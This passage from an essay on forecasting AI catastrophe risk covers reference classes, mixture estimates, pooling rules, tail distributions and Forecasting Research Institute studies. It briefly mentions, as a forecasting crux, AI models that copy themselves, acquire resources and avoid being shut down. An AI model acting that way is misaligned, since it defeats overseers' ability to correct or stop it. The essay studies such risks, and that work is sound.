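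The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and these are not. Computers run on electricity, and cars and airplanes grew out of the internal combustion engine. If the forecaster defined failure as playing a major part in a war that killed tens of millions, instead of causing extinction, at least eight entries would fail because of the world wars: the factory system, the railway, the steamship, the internal combustion engine, the dynamo, the motor vehicle, the airplane and mass production. The rule would then give (8 + 1)/(24 + 2), or 35%, for the next technology, but this would count the same two wars eight times. The harmless cases overlap in the same way, so the 24 entries contain less information than 24 independent trials would.

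The 3.8% estimate also counts each technology as one trial, though people have farmed for some 11,000 years and used the Internet for only a few decades. It is a chance over a technology's whole history to date, which has no fixed length, so it can't be compared with a forecast for 2050 without some adjustment. Counting years since the first farms instead gives a 25/11,026, or about 0.2%, chance of extinction over the next 25 years. That figure is too reassuring, because for nearly all of those years nobody had any technology that could have killed everyone.

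The true chance may still be close to zero, but believing so requires a reason other than the list. We can be sure that cars won't kill a tenth of humanity in the next five years without a record of 998 harmless inventions, because each crash involves a few people on one stretch of road and doesn't cause the next million crashes. A near-zero estimate for AI would need an equally good explanation of why its failures would stay small and separate.

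## How much does the choice of class change the estimate?

The nuclear record gives a rate per year, while the record of general-purpose technologies gives a chance per technology. To compare or combine them, a forecaster has to convert them to the same unit, such as the chance of a catastrophe within 25 years. These worked examples use round numbers for illustration, not estimates of the risk from AI.

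If the chance of an event like nuclear use is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 25 years is about 22% (1 − 0.99^25). Many such events would kill far less than a tenth of humanity. If 45% of them became catastrophes, the chance of a catastrophe within 25 years would be about 10%. That is above the middle estimate from the nuclear record, 3%, but well below the highest, 24%.

For the other class, suppose a general-purpose technology has a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe during its first century. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, any 25 years carry a quarter of it, or 0.1%. A forecaster who expects AI to do its worst harm late, as electricity did, would use a lower figure for the first 25 years. One who expects AI to develop much faster than electricity could assign the whole 0.4% to those years.

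### Mixing the two classes

Someone who is certain which class is right can just use its estimate, and with these numbers the choice changes the answer a hundredfold. Most people can't be certain. They can instead give each class a *class weight*, which is the probability that it is the right one for AI, and calculate a *mixture estimate*. If *w* is the weight on the weapon class, then

P = *w* · p(weapon) + (1 − *w*) · p(general)

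| Weight on the weapon class | Mixture estimate | Share that comes from the weapon class |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.05% | 99% |
| 10% | 1.09% | 92% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 50% |

The nuclear weapons class gives an estimate a hundred times higher than the general-purpose technology class. A forecaster who sees only a 10% chance that nuclear weapons are the right comparison therefore still gets more than nine-tenths of the combined estimate from them. Their share falls below half only if their weight is below 1 in 101. Thinking that AI is much more like electricity than like the bomb is not enough to justify an estimate near 0.1%, since even a forecaster who is 99% sure of this gets an estimate of about 0.2%.

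Even when the weapon class gets only 10% of the weight, its estimate can affect the total more than the general-purpose estimate does. Cutting the general-purpose estimate from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the total only from 1.09% to 1.01%, while cutting the weapon estimate from 10% to 3% lowers it from 1.09% to 0.39%. So people who mostly reject the nuclear comparison still have reason to care how dangerous nuclear weapons have been.

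After the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk of catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100 launches, while its managers said they aimed for 1 in 100,000 (Price, 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). Someone who was 99% sure of the managers' figure and gave the engineers' figure the other 1% should have put the risk at about 1 in 9,000, eleven times what the managers aimed for.

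The formula assumes that exactly one class is right. If AI carries both kinds of danger at once, the separate risks add up instead.

### Which average?

Many forecasters prefer to combine probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds rather than a weighted average. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999. With equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two odds, which is about 1 to 95, or a probability of about 1.0%. That is about a fifth of the 5.05% that ordinary averaging gives.

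*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the correct answer. Ordinary averaging is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. For example, a hiker might find a mushroom that is equally likely to be either of two species, one that kills 10% of the people who eat it and one that kills 0.1%. If 2,000 hikers ate such mushrooms, about 1,000 would eat each species, and about 101 would die. That is 5.05%, the ordinary average of the two rates. The geometric mean of the odds would predict only 21 deaths.

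The answer is different when two people have separate evidence about the same case. Suppose two forecasters both start at 1%. One finds evidence that raises her estimate to 10%, and the other finds unrelated evidence that lowers his to 0.1%. The two discoveries nearly cancel, so someone who knew both should end up at about 1.1%. Tammet and colleagues get this by multiplying the two forecasters' odds and dividing by the starting odds, which would otherwise count twice. The geometric mean suits other cases, such as when both forecasters are relying on the same evidence.

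*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that the geometric method has typically done better than ordinary averaging on real forecasts, perhaps because it gives more weight to very low probabilities. If nine forecasters say 10% and a tenth says 0.1%, the tenth may know something the others don't.

The two reference classes are more like the mushrooms. The 0.1% is only what follows *if* AI turns out to be like electricity, not inside information about AI, so ordinary averaging is the right rule for the mixture. The geometric mean is better for combining the final opinions of people who have each considered both classes. There is still a case for ordinary averaging if those opinions conflict and we can't tell whom to trust, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues. If two experts say 10% and 1%, ordinary averaging gives 5.5% and the geometric mean gives 3.2%.

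The geometric mean is also risky when a low number comes from an overconfident calculation. If the general-purpose estimate fell from 0.1% to one in a billion, the ordinary average would hardly change, but the geometric mean would drop from 1% to about 0.001%.

Published estimates of AI risk depend on this choice too. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI with broadly human abilities, but averaging the probabilities in the same analysis gives 9.7%. Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty is this wide, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. A minority of very high values can pull the average up to 9.7% even when most values are below 3%.

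The same thing happened in a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A headline figure for AI risk is therefore hard to interpret unless its author explains how they combined the answers.

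### How bad is a bad event?

Two forecasters can agree about how often AI will cause serious disasters but disagree about how large the disasters will be. Insurers model frequency and size separately. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies one of their models, the compound Poisson process, to AI. In this model, disasters occur at random at some average rate, and the size of each is drawn from a second distribution.

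A common model for event sizes is a *power law*, in which the chance that an event reaches at least size *x* is proportional to *x*^−α. The larger α is, the faster that chance falls as *x* grows. If an event kills at least a million people, the chance that it kills at least a billion is 1,000^−α.

The last column of this table gives the chance that AI causes at least one event within 25 years that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. The figures are based on an assumed average of one AI-caused event with at least a million deaths every 50 years.

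| Exponent α | Events ten times as large are rarer by a factor of | Chance that a million deaths becomes a billion | Catastrophe within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 100 | 1 in a million | Less than 1 in a million |

With an exponent of 0.5, events ten times as large are only about three times as rare, so the largest events cause most of the expected deaths. With an exponent of 2, smaller events cause most of them. The case for discounting years of uneventful use as evidence about the danger is therefore much stronger when the exponent is low.

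Wars have a low exponent. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses a value of about 0.53 for the larger wars between states since 1823. The median war between states killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) found exponents of about 0.5 to 0.8 for deaths in conflicts, earthquakes, storms and miscellaneous accidents. (Both papers report exponents one higher because they describe the probability of an exact size, rather than of at least that size.) An earlier study of terrorist attacks found 1.4 to 1.5, which would give an event that kills at least a million people roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing at least a billion.

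Computing is a general-purpose technology with a heavy tail (a low exponent), so the two classes don't divide neatly into heavy-tailed weapons and thin-tailed general-purpose technologies. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 cyber incidents that each hit several organizations. Incidents ten times as large were only five to seven times as rare, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.7 to 0.85. One flaw in shared software can hit many organizations at once, unlike a car crash.

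These losses are financial, though, and Henderson and colleagues estimated their relative sizes from the number of victims. They expect an event 100 times as large as the biggest of those years about once every 206 years, at a cost of $100 billion to $250 billion. That would be a severe loss for insurers, but far less harmful than the death of a tenth of humanity. A heavy tail makes extreme events less rare relative to ordinary ones, so the risk also depends on how harmful the ordinary ones are.

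The two parts of the insurers' model may be moving in opposite directions for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds signs that AI incidents are becoming rarer per use while the largest losses grow. In 2022 the notable case was an airline's chatbot that invented a refund policy, but by 2026 AI companies faced a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits. A forecaster who looks only at the incident rate could miss the rising tail risk and conclude that AI is getting safer.

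Historical data often aren't enough to determine the shape of a distribution's tail. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) concluded that the death tolls of historical pandemics are extremely fat-tailed. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalyzed the same 72 cases and found that a power law with an exponent of 0.34 fits them, but so does a log-normal distribution, in which very large events become rare more quickly. An epidemic that kills a million people has about a 9% chance of killing a billion under the power law and about a 1% chance under the log-normal. The largest epidemic on the list, the Black Death, killed roughly 140 million people, so there are no data in the range where the two curves differ most.

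Clauset and colleagues found that wars become very large by escalating. From one year to the next, fighting is about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tend to calm down, but wars between states show no such tendency. Repeated multiplication of this kind produces heavy tails. Harm from an engineered pathogen or an AI system that copies itself could grow the same way, since each infection or copy can lead to more. Such growth is much less likely when a chatbot gives one customer bad advice.

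### Changing the weights

Class weights should change as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the weapon class by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if that class is right than if the other is. Evidence that is three times more likely under the weapon class moves even odds to 3 to 1, which raises the weight from 50% to 75% and the mixture estimate from 5.05% to about 7.5%. If the weight starts at 10%, the same evidence raises it to 25% and the estimate from 1.09% to about 2.6%.

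In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, skeptics and people worried about AI tried to identify evidence that would change their minds. The questions most likely to sway the skeptics tended to involve lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without certain dangerous capabilities appearing.

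A dangerous capability might have a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if the weapon class is right and a 20% chance if the general-purpose class is right. If it appears, that is the threefold evidence above. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 40% to 80%, so an even weight on the weapon class falls to one third and the estimate falls to 3.4%. A forecaster who starts with even weights gives the capability a 40% chance of appearing, and 40% of 7.5% plus 60% of 3.4% is about 5.05%, the starting estimate. So anyone who would become more worried if the capability appeared has to become less worried if it doesn't.

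Much of the news about AI should hardly change the weights. Both sides expected ordinary employment figures in 2026, for example, so those figures have a likelihood ratio close to one. It is also easy to count the same evidence more than once. If ten tests measure much the same hacking skill, treating each as a separate piece of evidence with a ratio of three would multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, and make almost anyone certain that AI is like a weapon. We can multiply the ratios only if the test results are independent once we know which class is right.

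### When the argument for safety is wrong

The 0.1% for general-purpose technologies also depends on an argument that might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

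P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the overall probability of disaster is just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. The formula is another mixture estimate, with a sound argument and a flawed one in place of the two reference classes.

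A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is fairly generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and plenty of flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos predicted that a nuclear bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

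The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. An influential safety analysis for a particle collider in New York put the yearly risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion, but the argument took about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the analysis ignored an observation selection effect like the one in the nuclear record. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, so this flaw did no harm, but the experts hadn't known about it when they approved the collider.

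Arguments about how companies, governments and criminals will use AI are less reliable than arguments about particles. Suppose the case for slow and manageable diffusion gives a risk of 0.1%, but has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 5%. The combined estimate is 0.59%, about six times the original. The same allowance for error would lower a 99.9% estimate of catastrophe to about 90%, but a 10% estimate only to 9.5%.

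The way to defend a low estimate is to find a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Physicists did this when they considered whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued that any such black hole would quickly evaporate, and that if it didn't, similar black holes created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments for AI's safety each had a 10% chance of being wrong, there would be a 1% chance that both were wrong, and the 0.59% estimate would fall to about 0.15%.

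### Can any frightening comparison take over?

This arithmetic seems to give too much influence to anyone who can think of an extreme reference class. Someone could compare AI to the spread of modern humans, after which every other human species died out, and claim that this class implies an 80% chance of catastrophe. Giving it a weight of just 1% would add 0.8 percentage points to the estimate, four times the entire 0.2% estimate in the last row of the mixture table.

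Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Price accepts that the worry is generally reasonable, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. This reply works only if those people have some basis for their numbers, and Price agrees that any practical response has to rely on expertise.

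Ord and colleagues consider the related objection that their method might forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. AI is different because people have described specific ways it could kill many people, and nobody has explained why not building it would be as likely to cause the same disasters.

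Class weights add up to 100%, so two hundred frightening comparisons can't each have 1%, and adding a new one means reducing the weight on others. A comparison should get more weight if it leads to correct predictions about AI that milder comparisons don't. If it leads to no predictions before the final disaster, it can never lose weight by being wrong, which is a good reason to give it very little to begin with. Forecasters should also be careful about using 1% to mean "almost certainly not". If they really mean 1 in 10,000, mixing the weapon class's 10% with the other class's 0.1% gives 0.101%, so the weapon class hardly changes the estimate.

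When an estimate is already low, averaging in a reassuring comparison changes it less than an alarming one can, because the estimate has less room to fall than to rise. For example, adding a class that predicts no risk at all, with a weight of 10%, lowers an estimate of 1.09% only to 0.98%.

Comparisons that predict great benefits can matter more. If AI turns out to be like vaccines, it could prevent catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from pandemics and wars over the next 25 years is 4% without AI, and AI would halve it if the vaccine comparison is right. A forecaster who gives that comparison a weight of 20% should expect AI to remove 0.4 percentage points of risk. This reduces the chance that people suffer a catastrophe but not the chance that AI causes one, and both matter when deciding whether to develop AI faster or slower.

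## Do forecasters disagree because they use different classes?

Switching reference classes can, in theory, change a forecaster's estimate a hundredfold. But forecasters might disagree for other reasons, such as how capable they expect AI to become or how much they trust long arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has run two studies that collected forecasters' reasons along with their estimates.

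### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. The experts ranged from AI researchers to generalists who study threats to humanity.

Nobody can wait until 2100 to find out who deserves a prize. The organizers instead paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive rationales and also accurately predicted what other participants would forecast, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) explains. These were the median estimates for 2100, with specialists in each risk as the experts:

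| | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But their forecasts of extinction from nuclear weapons differed sevenfold, almost as large a ratio as for AI. Everyone who forecasts nuclear war draws on the same eighty years of history with the same weapon, so people can evidently disagree this much without disputing what the technology resembles.

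People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and biological risks. A general tendency to see the world as fragile or robust would explain this better than the choice of reference class for AI. If that choice were the main source of disagreement, it would be odd for the same people to disagree in the same direction about other dangers.

The superforecasters did not treat AI as just another general-purpose technology either. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, about twice their figure for AI, but thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a very rough chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction: about 2% for nuclear weapons and 18% for AI. The AI experts' medians give 25% for AI. So the two groups disagreed mostly about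 how likely an AI catastrophe was, and roughly agreed on how likely one would be to cause extinction.

We could still express their disagreement in class weights, but the weights would not be evidence of the forecasters' reasons. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate for an AI catastrophe comes to about 0.7% per 25 years, and the experts' to about 4%. If we use the mixture estimate's illustrative probabilities, 10% for the weapon class and 0.1% for general-purpose technologies, the superforecasters' estimate implies a weight of about 6% on the weapon class, and the experts' about 40%. The same arithmetic turns any estimate between 0.1% and 10% into a weight, whatever the forecaster was thinking.

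Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. The format may partly explain this. One participant, commenting on the announcement, recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames. Their feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then the participant had forgotten the question and had to work from old notes.

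The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The medians include only the people who stayed, and may not match what AI researchers in general believe.

### How the early forecasts turned out

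In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Institute scored participants on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. The median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035, but it happened in July 2025. Across that question and three about test scores, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

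The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. Assuming that technology changes slowly made forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

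The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule is close to pure reliance on precedent. It did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would do just as well in every year before a first catastrophe, so its success is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

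The Institute also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about the long run. Their track records therefore can't settle the dispute, at least until the next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

### A longer argument between fewer people

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with 22 people, half of them skeptics and half of them worried about AI. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organizers expected to say more than 10%. The study was designed to find out why the two groups disagreed. Because participants were chosen for their views, the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show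 how much people disagree in general.

The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, which is much more severe than the death of a tenth of humanity. The term means either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and held one-on-one video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view. By the end, the skeptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

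The participants also looked for *cruxes*, events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates if they did. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising ones, the participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about AI risk if it happened.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of forecasters, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

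Most of that small convergence would come from METR finding no such abilities, which would lower the median worried participant's forecast from 25% to about 23%. If METR did find them, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic gave that finding only a 1% chance.

Low estimates also limit how far a forecaster can expect any crux to raise them. If she gave herself a 20% chance of soon raising her estimate from 0.1% to 1%, her current estimate would already have to be at least 0.2%. So a skeptic can't coherently expect to learn something alarming, and the 5% figure partly reflects how far apart the groups began.

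Two other questions bear more directly on the case for comparing AI with nuclear weapons. One asked whether leading superforecasters in 2030 would be more than 90% sure that some technology capable of wiping out humanity would exist by 2100. The median skeptic would put the risk from AI at 0.75% if they were and 0.19% if they were not. The median worried participant would say 25% either way. The prospect of such a technology would make the skeptics more concerned, while the worried group seems to expect that a sufficiently capable AI would find some way to kill people anyway.

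On the other question, about rivalry, the worried group's median would rise to 40% if two major powers declared war on each other by 2030 and stayed at war for at least a year. The skeptics' median would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%. So rivalry, which is part of the nuclear argument, does matter to the worried group, but as a mechanism that makes AI more dangerous and not as a source of base rates.

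Economic growth was a poor crux. Neither median would move if American growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030. If world growth exceeded 15% in a year before 2070, a rate that neither electricity nor computing ever produced, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about extinction, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their minds. Those eight thought that AI this useful would probably be under control.

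These conditional forecasts are shaky. One question asked about two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour's thought on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

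### Which precedents did they use?

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that many of the arguments were about "how to think about reference classes for unusual events". The skeptics used precedents that look a lot like the general-purpose class. They started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. They pointed to self-driving cars, where the last few tasks took far longer than the first, and to old technologies that stayed in use after people predicted they would disappear. Some skeptics expected AI to remain a tool, with effects on the world like those of the internet.

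Skeptics also used a more dismissive reference class, technological scares and fads. One cited the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the 2022 tournament, had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI advances were mainly hype, and was unprepared to argue with them.

The worried group's main precedent was the arrival of humans on most continents, after which many of the large mammals there died out. The group expected people to fare similarly once AI was much more capable than humans. Rosenberg and colleagues give these extinctions, the Industrial Revolution, the year 2000 scare and economic growth after earlier inventions as examples of the historical classes that came up. Their list doesn't include nuclear weapons, though it isn't meant to be complete.

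The worried group couldn't have gotten its estimate from the nuclear record. The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.55%. Someone who gave AI the same chance would be much closer to the skeptics than to the worried group, whose median was 20%.

Several worried participants didn't want to use reference classes at all. One said that sticking close to them was less appropriate for AI than for most forecasts, and preferred to argue directly about how the technology would work. The skeptics replied that such arguments also belong to a reference class, long chains of reasoning about the future with vague terms and little evidence, which have often been wrong.

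The two groups also tended to frame the problem differently, with one considering what must go wrong for humanity to go extinct and the other what must go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 40% chance given that the earlier ones did, the chance of extinction is about 1%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of extinction. Neither set of inputs looks extreme or requires a comparison with an older technology.

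A reader of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the worried group may have little choice but to rely on theory. People who expect a break with the past have to explain why it would happen, whereas those who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the past as evidence.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about debates on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, sorts disagreements about AI risk into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. A dispute over reference classes can involve at least the first three, and the classes people name don't show which ones are involved. For example, two people who argue about whether AI is "like" the internet may mean different things by AI, believe different things about what it can do, or have different theories of how harm would happen.

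### Disagreement about when

The groups differed mainly on timing, and their forecasts were much closer over the very long run. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen within a thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 40%.

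| When a bad outcome from AI happens | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

(These are medians for separate questions, so the columns don't add up to the totals.)

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the worried group. But the skeptics gave a 20% chance that such AI would exist by then without being widely used, because of cost or deliberate human decisions, compared with 4% in the worried group. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the skeptics.

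The comparison with electricity and computing seems to matter most here, because it leads the skeptics to expect slow change. It doesn't make them very confident about the eventual outcome, since a 30% chance of disaster is far higher than the history of electricity would suggest. A forecast that ends in 2050 or 2100 therefore makes the two groups look more opposed about AI than they are.

We don't yet know how much of the remaining gap comes from reference classes. Rosenberg and colleagues based their observations about worldviews on reading the discussions, and didn't measure how much each difference contributed. They found clear differences in precedent, but forecasters who differed on precedent also differed on speed, AI's likely goals and the value of theory.

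### Should anyone use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such estimates at all. There is no suitable set of past cases for AI destroying humanity, and no well-tested theory for calculating the probability. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and they have had no chance to show that their judgment is reliable for events this rare.

They also distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and more measurements soon all but ruled out a collision. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects uncertainty about how events will unfold, which measurements today couldn't settle.

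Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when its true value may be zero and further research could show this. By this definition, the asteroid was a speculative risk, but nuclear war isn't. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative too. If AI systems don't develop the dangerous goals that people worry about, the risk was always zero, even if many experts put it at 5%.

This distinction is useful, but forecasters can still give a probability, as the astronomers did. If a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 20%, her estimate is 2%. The distinction does affect what she should do next, because research that could show the risk is zero is very valuable before anyone takes drastic precautions.

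Decisions also imply probabilities, even when nobody states them. Suppose a safety program costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of damage. On expected cost alone, the program is worth funding if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.02%. A government that rejects it on those grounds is acting as though the chance is lower, and could explain why it thinks so.

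Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has more force when a decision depends on the exact figure. Two groups of careful people finished two months of discussion at 0.12% and 20%, so an official could get almost any number by choosing whom to ask. Surveys don't remove this problem, because their headline figures depend on how the answers are combined. The dispute hardly matters for the $10 billion program, since even 0.12% is well above 0.02%. It would matter a great deal for a measure that made sense at 20% but not at 0.12%.

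One skeptic thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. In the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing risks to reducing AI risk, even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely.

### Which came first, the class or the estimate?

This evidence shows only which precedents people mention, and they may choose those to suit estimates they already hold. For example, people who are terrified of AI might compare it to the extinction of other mammals, while those who find the fear overblown might cite the Y2K bug.

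Karger and colleagues found signs of this kind of reasoning in the tournament. They think the failure to converge would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence impartially, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts only for the long run, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

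Each group in the smaller study also trusted its own side. The median skeptic expected to learn the most from whether superforecasters as a group became more worried by 2030. The median worried participant expected to learn the most from whether at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates. If they did, the worried group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's estimate would not change. Participants probably expected people they trust to change their minds only for good reasons. That is sensible, but it also lets two groups keep disagreeing for a long time.

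Some evidence points in the other direction. Superforecasters became known for forecasting politics and economics, where looking up how often something has happened is a standard first step, so they probably had this habit before they had a view on AI. One worried participant lowered an estimate during the study after learning more about how often other species had died out following the arrival of humans. That is a clear case of a base rate changing a forecast, but it is one person out of 22. Three others who lowered their estimates cited the response of governments and the public to AI.

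Researchers could separate cause from effect by randomly assigning people to read a history of either nuclear weapons or electricity, then asking everyone for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Neither of the Institute's studies did this, so neither can show that a comparison changes anyone's estimate.

Such an experiment would need careful wording. When the Institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An Institute employee commented that the tournament's participants were probably less affected by the format, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Still, a hundredfold difference between two comparisons would be hard to interpret unless everyone answered in the same form.

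Following the same people over time would also help. In 2025 the Institute announced a panel of experts who would forecast AI progress repeatedly. If panel members began comparing AI with a different technology months before they changed their risk estimates, that would suggest the comparison influenced the estimates. If they changed their estimates first, the comparison would look more like a justification.

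## Can AI belong to both classes?

The mixture estimate is for someone who thinks exactly one class is right for AI but doesn't know which. Someone who thinks AI has the properties of both, spreading through the whole economy while also making mass killing easier, needs a different calculation.

Suppose a traveler's bus will take either a mountain road, where 1 trip in 100 ends in a crash, or a valley road, where 1 in 1,000 does. If she thinks the two routes are equally likely, her risk is the average, 0.55%. If the bus instead has to take both roads, one after the other, her risk is about 1.1%, which is higher than on the mountain road alone and therefore higher than any average of the two.

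The same happens with the illustrative figures of 10% for the weapon class and 0.1% for general-purpose technologies. Weighting the two classes evenly gave a mixture estimate of 5.05%. But if AI carries the full risk of both classes, and the two risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − (0.9 × 0.999), or 10.09%. So someone who says AI is "a bit of both" can't simply average the two figures.

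A more realistic version of the view that AI belongs to both classes is that it is a general-purpose technology with many abilities, a few of which resemble weapons. Adding the full risks of both classes together is therefore crude.

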